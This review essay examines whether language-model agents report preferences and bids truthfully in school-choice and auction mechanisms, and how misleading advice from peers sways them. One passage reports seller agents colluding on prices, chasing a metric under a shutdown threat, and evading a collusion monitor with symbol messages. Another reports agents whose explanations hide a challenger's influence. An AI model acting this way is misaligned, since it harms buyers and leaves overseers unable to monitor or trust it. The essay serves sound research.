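The 500 participants in Cerrone and colleagues' experiment played in markets of five students and five one-seat schools. They knew everybody's preferences and priorities, and earned between 3 and 25 points, at €0.25 a point, depending on the school they got. Before playing, they had to answer nine control questions correctly. The experimenters gave no advice about truthfulness, partly because "truth is always best" would have been correct in only one of the three markets.

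Hoshino and colleagues took three of their five profiles and the instructions for the two mechanisms from this experiment, so the markets and rules match well. The participants' situations differ more. People kept the same role for 20 periods and were paid, while the models made a single decision in each trial and had only a goal in their instructions. The models also received a finished list labelled as their true preferences, which makes copying very easy. Finally, 100 trials with one model measure how consistently that model behaves, rather than how much decision-makers vary, as a sample of 100 different people would.

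In the two profiles where the adjusted mechanism can be manipulated, the models were truthful 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% for people. Differences in design probably don't explain all of that 40-point gap. Under the adjusted mechanism the gap was smaller, with 87% for the models and about 70% for people. This comparison is less exact because the models faced a variant that removes schools from lists without consent, while Hoshino's human range does not separate the variants. Cerrone and colleagues found that people were less truthful under that variant than when they could refuse.

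People were more truthful under the adjusted mechanism than under ordinary deferred acceptance, while the models were more truthful under the ordinary one. This reversal is more informative than the gaps between people and models, because it compares each kind of participant with itself under two rules. Cerrone and colleagues suggest that the adjusted mechanism is so hard to manipulate that people may give up and state their real preferences. The models did not respond to complexity in that way. Before collecting data, Hoshino and his co-authors had registered a prediction that models would be less truthful than people under the adjusted mechanism, since it sometimes rewards a false ranking, but this prediction failed.

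### Top trading cycles and the Boston mechanism

It would be easy to conclude that language models are simply more honest than people, but two of the five mechanisms don't fit.

Gemini misreported more often under top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, than under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which isn't. GPT-5.2 usually misreported more often under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. Both models were generally less truthful under top trading cycles than under deferred acceptance. Some groups of people have been more truthful than Gemini under top trading cycles, with truthful-reporting rates of 87% to 96% in one experiment in Hoshino's review.

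These false rankings made some results inefficient. In profiles 2 and 4, truthful rankings would have given an efficient result under deferred acceptance, top trading cycles and the adjusted mechanism. In practice, deferred acceptance gave efficient results more often than the other two, because more agents misreported under those two. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the agents either failed to understand the more complicated rules or reasoned too cleverly about them, but say they could not tell which.

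Agents often misreported under the Boston mechanism, and doing so often seemed to work. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers compared each agent's partner with the one it would have had if every agent had been truthful. Agents that misreported often did better than this baseline. One agent in profile 3 misreported particularly often. That agent and two in profile 5 usually got a partner they liked at least as much as the one they would have had under truthful reporting. Under the adjusted mechanism, false rankings often left agents worse off, even in profiles where a well-chosen false ranking could have helped.

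This comparison doesn't establish that the false ranking caused the gain. Other agents in the same market also misreported, and an agent could have benefited from their reports rather than its own. A cleaner test would rerun the mechanism with the agent's true ranking in place of the false one, while keeping the rankings the other agents submitted unchanged.

GPT-5.2's truthfulness also varied with the story. It was less truthful as a job seeker than as a student or parent under deferred acceptance, its adjusted version and top trading cycles. Across the study, the average truth-telling rate was about four percentage points lower in the job market than in the other two stories, a difference significant at the 1% level. The size of the gap is uncertain because the published averages, 58% to 62%, look too low to be averages over the five mechanisms. Comparing advised job seekers with unadvised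 students would mix the effect of the advice with the effect of the story.

### Bids

An agent can copy a ranking or a value from the prompt, but it can shade a bid by any amount. Shah and colleagues tested five models in auctions with three bidders: GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025), GPT-5-mini (August 2025) and the small open model Llama-3-8B (April 2024). Only GPT-5-mini used extended reasoning before each decision. All bidders in an auction used the same model and were instructed to maximise expected profit.

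The study covered seven auction formats. In the sealed-bid formats, the winner pays her own bid (first-price) or the second-highest bid (second-price). In the clock formats, the price rises in 50-cent steps, and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay. The last one left pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. Bidders learn when others leave in the open clock but not in the closed clock. The clock formats, like the second-price auction, are strategy-proof when bidders know their own values. In a first-price auction, a bidder who bids her full value can never profit. With three bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, the equilibrium bid in that auction is two thirds of value.

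To compare auction formats, the researchers divided the average distance between actual and theoretically best bids by the average best bid. In the second-price auction with independent values from $0 to $49, a score of 8.7% means that bids were off by about $2.10 on average.

| Format | People | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 24.8% | 0.1% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 24.1% | 38.2% |
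| Second-price, independent values | 5.6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 3.0% | 9.7% | 54.9% |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3% | 1.4% | 10.7% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 53.1% |
| Open clock, related values | 3.5% | no bids | 0.8% | too few bids | 5.7% | too few bids |
| Closed clock, related values | 5.8% | no bids | 0.5% | 1.3% | too few bids | too few bids |
| First-price, common value | 47.6% | 30.2% | 60.0% | 59.5% | 54.1% | 53.7% |
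| Second-price, common value | 18.2% | 14.8% | 40.6% | 30.9% | 27.2% | 32.3% |

The human column needs some caution because its bids for the private-value formats are simulated. Shah and colleagues did not have the original bids, so they fitted a simple model of bidding to published summary figures and generated bids from it. They use the results only to compare the order of formats and the direction of errors. Like people, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, and better in clock auctions than in sealed-bid ones wherever there were enough bids to judge. GPT-5-mini has no bids for the clock auctions because it wrote out the best strategy instead of going through the steps.

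The models often erred in a different direction from people. The human figures for second-price auctions with independent values come from Kagel and Levin's 1993 experiment, in which 67% of bids were above value, 27% at value and 6% below. About 31% of GPT-4o's bids were within 2% of value, and 81% of the rest were too low. For Gemini, 74% of bids were within 2% of value, and all the rest were too low. Claude erred more like people, with 27% of its bids close to value and two thirds of the rest too high.

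GPT-4o and Claude were about as truthful as people in that auction, but they did worse when values were related. In that case, 9% of GPT-4o's bids and 3% of Claude's were within 2% of value, while about half of the bidders in a human experiment with a similar format played the truthful strategy. The studies' tolerances for counting a bid as truthful may differ somewhat, but not by enough to make these models look more honest than people.

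GPT-4o's errors in the first-price and second-price auctions with independent values suggest that it bids somewhat below value in both. For an item worth $30, the best bids are $20 in the first-price auction and $30 in the second-price one. With an average-sized error in its usual direction, GPT-4o would bid roughly $24.50 and $28. Advice to leave a margin in a second-price auction would push its bids even further below value, and an experimenter who looked only at the advised bids would overestimate the advice's effect.

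Settings unrelated to the rules can also shift the baseline. In the second-price auction with independent values, GPT-4o's average error was 14.8%, 8.7% and 12.9% at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Most errors were underbids at all three temperatures.

In the common-value auctions, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but each has only a noisy signal of its value. The winner tends to be the bidder whose signal most overestimated the value, so a bidder who ignores this pays too much. Even GPT-5-mini made sizeable errors. Winning GPT-4o bidders lost an average of 2.54 in first-price auctions with four bidders and 5.55 with seven. These agents did not account for what winning implied about other bidders' signals, and an agent with this weakness may also misjudge how much to learn from another agent's message.

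Repetition did not reduce GPT-4o's errors. Shah and colleagues had it play 15 rounds of first-price and second-price auctions, and after each round they showed it all the bids, the price and its own profit. In the first-price auction, its average error was 25.2% in both the first five rounds and the last five. In the second-price auction, it went from 12.8% to 14.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. The lack of progress in the second-price auction isn't surprising, because a bidder there often sees no loss from a false bid. But a winner in a first-price auction who sees the other bids can calculate exactly how much it overpaid, and GPT-4o still did not improve. The researchers tested only GPT-4o, so newer models might or might not learn.

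### Default, norm or calculation

A model that receives no advice could report truthfully because it copies the list or value in the prompt, because it follows a norm of honesty even when honesty doesn't benefit it, or because it works out that the truthful report is best.

The same models with the same lists misreported far more under the Boston mechanism than under deferred acceptance. Neither copying nor an unconditional norm explains this, because both predict the same truth-telling rate under every mechanism. GPT-5-mini's bids are even stronger evidence against both explanations. It bid almost exactly its value in the second-price auction and a third below its value in the first-price auction, in line with theory in both cases. Even GPT-4o responded to some changes in the rules. In simulated online auctions with a fixed closing time, the eventual winner last raised its bid in the final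 scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions, compared with 2 of 30 when late bids extended the auction.

Copying may still explain many of the truthful rankings. A model could copy its preference list unless it sees a reason to change it. The Boston mechanism often gives it one. A model may also think it has found a reason under top trading cycles, where there never is one, because the rules are complicated. If this is right, the models resemble Guillén and Hing's participants, many of whom were truthful until somebody gave them a reason not to be. Their high rates of truthful reporting under deferred acceptance may then fall when they are given a plausible argument for playing safe.

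It is also hard to tell whether the agents work out the best ranking or recall it. In Hoshino's experiment, their written reasoning sometimes named the mechanism and its dominant strategy, although the prompt contained neither, so both were presumably in the models' training data. A model that identifies deferred acceptance and recalls that truthful ranking is optimal can give the right ranking without working through the rules. It could also recall that the Boston mechanism rewards strategic rankings. The reversed version of deferred acceptance that Guillen Alvarez describes would be a good test, since a model relying on memory would probably submit its true order there too.

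All seven models in these two studies predate 2026, and the newest, GPT-5.2, ran without extended reasoning. GPT-5-mini's results suggest that reasoning might remove many of the errors under top trading cycles. But reasoning would probably also make agents better at finding false rankings that benefit them under the Boston mechanism, so a more capable model could be more truthful under top trading cycles but less truthful under Boston.

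## What other agents' suggestions do to a language-model agent's report

It is not known whether misleading advice would change language-model agents' reports as much as it changed people's reports in Guillén and Hing's experiment. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a language-model agent with a known preference or value receives misleading advice from another agent and then reports to a mechanism. The agents that Hoshino and colleagues and Shah and colleagues studied received no advice.

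The closest evidence comes from markets where agents message each other before quoting prices, and from quizzes where agents see other agents' wrong answers before responding.

### How much a shifted bid could cost

It is easier to calculate how much harm misleading messages could do than how much they are likely to do. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the protocols through which AI agents hire and pay one another, models a bidder whose bid depends partly on what others have told it. An agent that values the item at *v* and has read messages *m* bids *v* + *s*(*m*). The shift *s*(*m*) is zero after a neutral message and at most δ in either direction after any other message that leaves the relevant facts unchanged.

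If every bidder in a second-price auction bids within δ of its true value, the winner's value is at most 2δ below the highest value. A bidder with a lower value can win only if the amount it overbids and the amount its rival underbids together close the gap between their values, and each amount is at most δ. With δ = 3, a bidder who values the item at 25 could bid 28 and beat one who values it at 30 but bids 27.

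A seller could also profit without changing who wins, by using sales talk that raises every bid by δ. The winner then pays δ more. If two bidders value the item at 30 and 25, a shift of 3 raises the price from 25 to 28 and cuts the winner's gain from 5 to 2. With a shift of 6, the winner pays 31 for an item worth 30. The seller doesn't need to know anyone's value to do this.

Truthful bidding is still the best strategy in this model, and the messages only stop the agent from following it. Sun and colleagues assume the size of δ, and their results hold for any value, so somebody would have to measure δ to find out whether the problem is serious.

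### The missing experiment

Such an experiment could put a language-model agent in H's place and use the four groups that Guillén and Hing used with people: no advice, right advice, wrong advice, and both. It would need a fifth group that receives a message of similar length without advice, because some models change their answers when they receive any message. The right and wrong advice should also be equally long and well argued, which they were not in the human experiment.

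The adviser could be another student's agent, an agent with nothing at stake, or the assignment office. An experimenter can easily construct a market in which the adviser gains by misleading H. Suppose the city uses top trading cycles, with the priorities from the earlier example. Student 1 likes D best and A second, student 2 likes B best, and student 3 likes C best. If H ranks truthfully, she trades priorities with student 1 and gets B, and student 2 ends up at A. If H puts D first, she gets D immediately, students 1 and 2 then trade, and student 2 gets B. So student 2's agent has a reason to tell H's agent that D is the safe choice, and H loses 5 if her agent follows this advice. The experimenter could disclose this conflict of interest to some agents and hide it from others.

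In the second-price auction, the obvious example of an adviser with a stake in the outcome is a rival bidder. If the item is worth 30 to the agent and 25 to the rival, the rival gains nothing when the agent bids 30. If the rival persuades the agent to bid 20, the rival wins, pays 20 and gains 5.

Experimenters should also send the same message to agents under the Boston mechanism, in a market where it is good advice. An agent that understands the rules would reject the advice under top trading cycles and follow it under the Boston mechanism, whereas an agent that just conforms would follow it under both. An agent that ignores all messages from other agents would reject it under both, so an experimenter who used only strategy-proof mechanisms could mistake this agent for one that understands the rules.

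After the agent has reported, the experimenter should ask it what each school is worth to the family, to check whether the advice changed its beliefs about the schools. Asking the agent for its reasons would help less. Zhu and colleagues collect a short written plan before each auction bid but caution that such plans may not reveal the computation behind the bid.

An experiment like this would be cheap to run. It would need about 140 trials per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the truth-telling rate from 95% to 85%, and far fewer to detect a fall as large as the one Guillén and Hing found. The trials should vary the values, the priorities and the wording, because repeating one prompt 140 times would mostly measure how one model responds to that prompt.

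### Messages between sellers

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let language-model agents exchange suggestions about what was profitable. Their market had five buyers, who valued each lot of metal at $100, and five sellers, whose cost was $80 per lot. Over 30 rounds, buyers posted bids and sellers posted asks (the prices at which they offered to sell). The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set each trade's price halfway between the two. Each agent could trade one lot per round.

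Each agent's instructions stated its cost or value, which was private. The researchers told the sellers to maximise their company's profit. In the main condition, each seller could send one message per round, which all other sellers read before their next ask. The instructions did not suggest using the messages to raise prices. The researchers ran ten sessions with messages and ten without, using GPT-4.1, then added other conditions.

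| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 (385–919) |
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 (381–521) |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 (258–481) |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 (200–593) |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 (326–579) |

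Sellers that could send messages asked for higher prices on average, and their asks became more alike as the session went on. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, which did not see the messages, rated how far each seller's private reasoning showed an intention to coordinate. Its ratings were significantly higher when sellers could communicate. The effect on trade prices is less certain, since the two intervals overlap.

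Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, the midpoint between cost and value, as the competitive price. But with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price between $80 and $100 clears the market, so an average of $90.52 is by itself weak evidence of collusion. The coordination ratings and the increasingly similar asks are better evidence.

The messages may have made the sellers worse off, since their average profit was lower with messages than without, though these intervals overlap too. Dividing profit by the average margin gives roughly 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. Sellers that encouraged each other to hold out for high prices probably missed sales. If so, their messages would count as misleading advice even though every sender shared the recipients' interest in profit.

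The chief executive of the sellers' own company told them in a message that management was tracking the average price of their closed trades, and that they would be "decommissioned" if they did not keep healthy margins. Trade prices rose to about $96, a much larger and clearer change than the earlier messages had produced, but total profit did not rise. The sellers seem to have pursued the price management said it was tracking at the expense of the profit they had originally been told to pursue. An instruction from an agent's principal may therefore change the agent's report far more than a peer's suggestion does.

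Under oversight, another agent read the sellers' messages and scored them for collusion. Once it gave the top score, it limited every seller to five-character messages. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate with single symbols, such as a downward arrow to propose lower prices. Oversight reduced coordination and prices when there was no pressure for profit, but under that pressure prices stayed near $96.

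This experiment can't show how a seller responds to a particular piece of bad advice, because all five sellers wrote and read messages freely. An ask is also a poor measure of honesty in this market because it affects the price the seller receives. Asking for more than $80 can therefore be sensible, and the sellers did so with or without messages. An experiment with four ordinary sellers and one that sends scripted messages would be more informative, especially if it used a strategy-proof mechanism.

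### Wrong answers from other agents

Researchers have studied conformity in language models much more thoroughly with factual questions. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025), which introduced the BenchForm benchmark, measured models' responses to correct and wrong guidance from peers separately. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, compared responses to the two kinds of guidance within one design.

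The experiment used 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven sets, covering logic puzzles, science, common misconceptions and other subjects. Each of four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answered a question alone, then saw answers from six simulated peers and answered again. The peers stated their choice ("I go with (B)") without arguing for it. In the split condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the unanimous conditions, all six gave either the correct answer or the same wrong one.

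| Model | Right answers abandoned: split peers | Right answers abandoned: all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected: split peers | Wrong answers corrected: all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

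Qu and colleagues conclude that these models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with when their peers were split, the models abandoned 47 percentage points more of their right answers when the peers were unanimously wrong, but corrected only 19 points more of their wrong answers when the peers were unanimously right.

But their baseline exaggerates the difference. In it, the six peers were split and three already gave the correct answer, so making them all correct added only three votes for that answer. Making them all wrong removed those three votes and put all six behind one wrong answer. Without the baseline, the gap is much smaller. Models abandoned 63% of their right answers when every peer was wrong and corrected 52% of their wrong answers when every peer was right. Qu and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions models initially got wrong were probably harder,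 which would make correction rarer even if the models weighed both kinds of advice equally.

Models differed widely in how they responded to peers. Qwen followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. Gemma rarely followed its peers, which protected its right answers, but when it was wrong and all six peers gave the right answer, it failed to correct itself 95% of the time. Mistral often changed its answers whatever its peers said, including 44% of them when all six peers said they were unsure.

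#### Larger groups and longer arguments

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that each had to make a decision after reading five other agents' answers and reasons. The researchers secretly instructed some of these peers to choose a wrong answer and make a plausible case for it. The questions tested difficult academic knowledge, social bias, and the choice of software tools. The deciding agents included Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

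Five honest peers usually left accuracy unchanged or raised it slightly. Most models' accuracy also held up with one or two dishonest peers, but it fell sharply with three, a majority of the five. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10% when all five peers were dishonest. The pattern was similar when the deciding agent was a reasoning model.

When Ko and colleagues lengthened a lone dishonest peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, accuracy fell on most tasks. On the social-bias questions, the smaller Qwen model lost about 3 to 4 percentage points. The larger one lost about 10 points on questions whose text contained enough information to settle the answer, and almost none on the rest. Longer arguments usually contain more claims as well as more words, so it is hard to tell which lowered accuracy. Either way, three fluent paragraphs about the dangers of listing a popular school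 may be more persuasive than Guillén and Hing's few sentences.

Three dishonest peers also lowered the smaller Qwen model's accuracy more when the larger, more capable Qwen model wrote their arguments. Emphasising the writer's expertise or presenting a formal argument had little additional effect on the smaller model but lowered the larger model's accuracy on academic questions. A more capable agent may therefore be better at noticing bad advice but also more easily swayed by a well-made argument.

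The deciding agent had instructions to integrate its peers' opinions, and it did not commit to its own answer before reading them. Some of what Ko and colleagues call conformity could therefore be obedience to that instruction. An agent instructed to report the family's preferences would not be obliged to integrate other agents' opinions.

#### Comparison with people

Language models may follow their peers more closely than people do. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared discussions among people with discussions among language-model agents in a card-selection task. It used one equation to predict each participant's selection from their previous selection, the average of the others' selections, and their initial private choice. The models followed their peers more closely than people did, although the initial choice still mattered for both. The comparison is rough because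 the equation described the human discussions less well.

### The adviser's identity and interests

In most of these experiments, the peers were anonymous or had ordinary first names. The same message might have quite different effects if it came from a rival's agent, a colleague or the assignment office.

Job titles had a small effect in the quizzes. When the peers were split, models abandoned 20.6% of their right answers if one peer had a title such as "team leader", up from 15.6% without the title. In another test, Qu and colleagues increased the number of titled peers from one to five, and models moved towards the titled peers' answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong. But the titled peers all gave the same answer and the untitled ones all gave the opposite, so each added title also added a vote for the titled peers' answer, and the test doesn't show how much of the change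 was due to authority.

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested identity and interest more directly, and with current models. Its twelve configurations included three GPT-6 models, three Claude 5.5 models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. Each model played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated an account balance for a fictional manufacturer. In one case, the manufacturer had set aside $850,000 to cover customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected about $1.95 million.

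After the model gave its estimate, someone told it the estimate was too high or too low, without giving a reason, and asked it to reconsider. This person was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm, or the client's chief financial officer. A neutral request to confirm or revise the estimate served as a control.

The partner's disagreement significantly changed the average estimate in nine of the twelve configurations, compared with the control. The colleague's and the outside reviewer's each did so in seven. But when the finance chief pushed for a figure closer to the company's own, none of the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus or Claude Sonnet moved towards it in any trial. Wang infers that models distinguish between people with and without a stake in the result, rather than between insiders and outsiders.

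That conclusion is too strong for some of the models. The GPT-6 models and Opus almost never moved towards the company's figure when the partner pushed for it either. They moved only when somebody pushed them towards the more cautious estimate, so their refusal of the finance chief's request is weak evidence of how they judge advisers. Sonnet and Gemma are better evidence because both gave way to the partner in either direction, but Sonnet never lowered its estimate at the finance chief's request and Gemma hardly ever did.

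The models revised their estimates less when they were offered a personal benefit. In some trials, the partner mentioned that the model was the front runner for promotion, or the finance chief mentioned a job opening at the client. The models described these offers as a threat to their independence.

An agent may not be as suspicious of a rival bidder. Auditing standards explicitly do not count a client's unsupported opinion as evidence, and models' training data probably includes a great deal about auditors' independence. It probably includes much less about the interests of other families' agents in a school-assignment procedure. Wang's advisers were also people with clearly stated roles, whereas an AI agent can hide its stake or claim to be neutral.

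Earlier evidence is less reassuring. Wang cites an experiment by Balakavi in which an agent assessed sales leads. When the sales representative's claims conflicted with the records, the agent nearly always followed the representative, even though the representative had an interest in the result. Records can be out of date, so believing a representative is not always a mistake. But an agent that disregards written records so readily may also disregard a value written in its instructions.

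Agents may find advisers more persuasive when the advisers resemble them. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites evidence that agents adopt wrong answers more often from sources that are similar to them in identity. On several tasks in Ko's experiment, dishonest peers based on the larger Qwen model harmed Qwen agents' performance more than dishonest peers based on GPT-4o did. Ko and his co-authors suggest that agents find arguments from their own model family more convincing. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o argued less effectively for answers it had been told to defend. If Ko's explanation is right, a system in which most agents run on the same model would be especially vulnerable to bad advice.

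The newest models appear harder to influence than the older ones in the quiz experiments. GPT-6 Astra didn't change its estimate in any trial with the outside reviewer, while Gemma 4 did in 97% of them. But Wang's models faced one person who gave no argument, so his results don't show how Astra would respond to five agents that agree and argue well.

### Answers and private values

An agent that gives up a correct quiz answer when its peers disagree has often behaved reasonably. Suppose a question has four options, each peer is right 60% of the time, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three. A peer is then 4.5 times as likely to choose an option when it is correct as when another option is. If six peers agree on one option, and the equally reliable agent chose another, the peers' option is about 1,800 times as likely to be correct, provided they all answered independently.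 The peers in these experiments were scripted or dishonest, but the agents had no way of knowing that, so their mistake was at most to treat the peers as honest and independent.

A value stated in the agent's instructions differs from a quiz answer because the other agents cannot know it. They have never met the family, so their agreement that it values B at 12 is no evidence against the stated 20. An agent that sensibly follows its peers in quizzes should ignore them here, however many there are. The conformity rates in the quizzes therefore probably overstate how often agents would change their minds about a stated value.

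But misleading advice about a mechanism rarely disputes the family's values. "Put D first, because you may lose it otherwise" is a claim about how the rule works, and judging whether it is true takes reasoning much like that in the quizzes. An agent that doesn't fully understand top trading cycles may reasonably think that five other agents who agree know better. The quiz results are therefore more relevant to this kind of advice, especially under the more complicated mechanisms, where models misreport more often even without advice.

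Several differences still make prediction difficult. An agent can check advice about a strategy-proof mechanism by working through the rules, but it cannot always check a factual claim by reasoning alone. A quiz question has one right answer, while a false ranking often leads to the same school as the true one. A delegate is also supposed to represent a principal's preferences, unlike an agent taking a quiz. That could make it more resistant to other agents, or it could lead it to accept "safe" advice out of caution on the family's behalf.

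Experiments on preferences do not fill this gap. *LLMs Trust Their Own* notes that unanimous peers can override models' initial answers on preference benchmarks as well as factual ones. But when a model is asked for a preference, it usually gives its own leaning, which it may have little reason to defend, whereas a model given somebody else's preference to represent has been instructed to act on it.

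The quizzes are probably more useful for choosing which models to test than for predicting their truth-telling rates. A model like Mistral-7B, which often changes its answer when peers say only that they are unsure, is unlikely to be a reliable delegate. It is less clear whether a model like Gemma-2-9B would be reliable, because it might keep a false ranking despite good advice as well as a truthful one despite bad advice.

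### Defences

Qu and colleagues tested two simple defences. Without them, models abandoned 64% of their right answers when their peers unanimously gave a wrong one. Asking the models to think step by step reduced this to 37%, but also made them less likely to correct their wrong answers when peers were right. Asking them to reconsider after their second answer reduced it to 41%, but also lowered the share of wrong answers they corrected when peers were unanimously right, from 53% to 33%. Reconsidering mostly returned models to their original answers and didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

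That makes it a poor defence in a quiz, but it might work well for reports to a strategy-proof mechanism. An agent that already has the family's true ranking gains nothing from advice about how to rank, so returning to its original answer is usually right. The agent could even fix its report before reading any messages, though nobody seems to have tested this. Fixing the report early would fail if the original report were false, which happens fairly often with Gemini under top trading cycles. It would also make the agent ignore real news, such as the closure of B's music department.

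Sun and colleagues describe a way for an agent to use some information from other agents' messages. The agent commits in advance to a fixed rule that calculates its bid from a private value and a standardised record of verified facts. The value must not depend on other agents' messages, and two messages that contain the same facts must produce the same record, so persuasive wording cannot affect the bid. In the school example, a similar system could check whether B is closing its music department and update the family's value for B before ranking the schools, while discarding the claim that D is the safe choice. Building a filter that reliably separates facts from persuasion is difficult, and Sun and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

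Wang's recommendation for audits is similar but relies on procedure instead of software. An organisation should let its agent revise a judgment only when somebody provides new evidence, decide in advance who may challenge it, and test how it responds to pressure before deploying it. His results suggest that models can partly follow the rule about new evidence. They usually explained that they had kept an estimate because the challenger offered no new evidence. But when they changed an estimate, they usually cited the case materials and did not mention the challenger, so a reviewer who read only the explanation would often miss the challenger's influence.

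An agent could also weigh its peers' advice by their past reliability. Qu and colleagues recommend this in place of trusting job titles, but they did not test it. It makes sense for quizzes, where a peer's past answers can be marked right or wrong, but it is harder to apply to advice about reports, because bad advice often does no visible harm. In the four example markets, putting D first under deferred acceptance leaves H worse off in only one, so an adviser who always recommends it would appear to have a good record. To score the adviser fairly, someone would have to work out what the agent would have got without the advice. A good record also does not protect against an adviser that is honest until it has a stake in the outcome.

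## How agents trained by reward weigh advice and learn what to report

A reward-trained agent tries different reports, records the reward it gets for each and shifts towards those with higher rewards. It can find a good report this way without understanding the mechanism. But it learns only from differences in reward, and in a strategy-proof mechanism a false report often brings exactly the same reward as the true one.

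For example, an agent in an auction can learn with *multiplicative weights*, a standard learning algorithm. The agent gives every possible bid a weight and chooses each bid with a probability proportional to its weight. After each auction, it multiplies each weight by 1 + η*u*, where *u* is what that bid would have earned against the rival's actual bid and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Bids that would have earned more therefore become more likely relative to the others. The algorithm *minimises regret*, meaning that in the long run its average payoff is about as high as that of the best single bid in hindsight.

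### Bids that all earn nothing

Suppose an agent values an item at 25 and repeatedly bids in second-price auctions against a rival that always bids more than 25. The agent may bid any whole number from 0 to 25. All 26 bids lose and earn zero, so the agent's weights on them never change. If the weights start equal, the agent will still bid its true value in only one auction in 26, on average, after a million rounds. It has no regret, because no other permitted bid would have earned more. A rival that values the item at 30 has no reason to settle on bidding 30, because every bid from 26 to 30 wins at the same price.

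Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, prove that two agents can get into this situation by themselves. Their theorem covers two bidders with fixed values *v* > *w* who both use multiplicative weights. Bids come in small steps of ε, and neither agent can bid above its value. The proof has three steps:

1. For the low bidder, bidding *w* never does worse than any other bid, so the probability of that bid never falls. The agent therefore keeps bidding *w* in at least a fixed share of auctions.
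2. Each time it does, the high bidder would lose with a bid below *w* and gain with a bid just above *w*. Its weights on the losing bids shrink so fast that it makes such bids only a limited number of times.
3. From then on, the low bidder loses whatever it bids, and its weights stop changing relative to each other.

In the limit, the high bidder's bids are spread evenly between *w* and *v*, and the low bidder still makes every bid from 0 to *w* with positive probability. The high bidder always wins and pays less than *w* on average. In simulations with values of 1 and 0.5, the average price was about 0.27, compared with 0.5 under truthful bidding. Another common algorithm, which adds random noise to each bid's record and then picks the bid with the best one, gave a similar price of 0.26.

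### Habits that advice could plant

These auctions include no adviser, but we can infer from the arithmetic what advice could do. Suppose η is 0.02 and an agent values the item at 30, but advice has left it with 1,000 times as much weight on a bid of 20 as on a bid of 30. If the rival always bids 25, a bid of 30 earns 5 and a bid of 20 earns nothing, so the weight on 30 grows by 10% per auction relative to the weight on 20. The weights are equal after about 73 auctions, and after another 73 the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of 30, the truthful bid. The odds stay at 1,000 to 1 in favour of 20 if the rival always bids 35, because both bids lose, or if it always bids 15, because both bids win and earn 15.

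A habit learned from advice should therefore fade where it lowers the agent's payoff and persist where it doesn't. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) suggests the same for a broader class of learners. Nisan and Zerah call an action empirically dominated if some other action has beaten it, not just tied with it, in almost every round so far. *Domination-avoiding* agents learn to almost never play such actions, and the paper proves that many standard algorithms are domination-avoiding, including multiplicative weights with a learning rate that falls over time. Such an agent must drop the bid of 20 against a rival that always bids 25, but the definition allows it to keep bidding 20 against one that always bids 15 or 35. Nisan and Zerah study price competition and do not themselves draw this conclusion about auctions.

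Many false reports lower an agent's payoff only occasionally. Under deferred acceptance, the advised ranking, which puts D first, lowers H's payoff by 5 in only one of the four example markets, so the truthful ranking doesn't empirically dominate it. But most of the algorithms discussed here are also *mean-based*, meaning they rarely choose an action once its total payoff has fallen far enough behind another's. If the four markets came up equally often, the advised ranking would fall behind the truthful one by an average of 1.25 per round, and a mean-based agent would eventually abandon it.

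Costly habits may also last longer than this reasoning suggests. This form of multiplicative weights requires the agent to know what every bid would have earned. An agent that sees only the payoff from its own bid would bid 30 about once in 1,000 auctions at first, so it would learn far more slowly.

Pricing experiments show that some learners may never correct a costly habit. In simulations that Nisan and Zerah cite, two sellers set prices by *Q-learning*, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward from each action in each situation. They typically captured about 70% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, although each could have gained in the short run by undercutting the other. Nisan and Zerah's explanation is that a Q-learning agent can give up payoff now if it expects more later. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) instead attributes the result to incomplete learning,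 in which firms never discover what undercutting would earn them. If that is right, an agent could also keep a misleading habit because it stopped experimenting too soon.

### Telling one's own agent a false value

A person who bids through a learning agent has to tell the agent what the item is worth to her. In repeated second-price auctions, telling it the truth can be a mistake.

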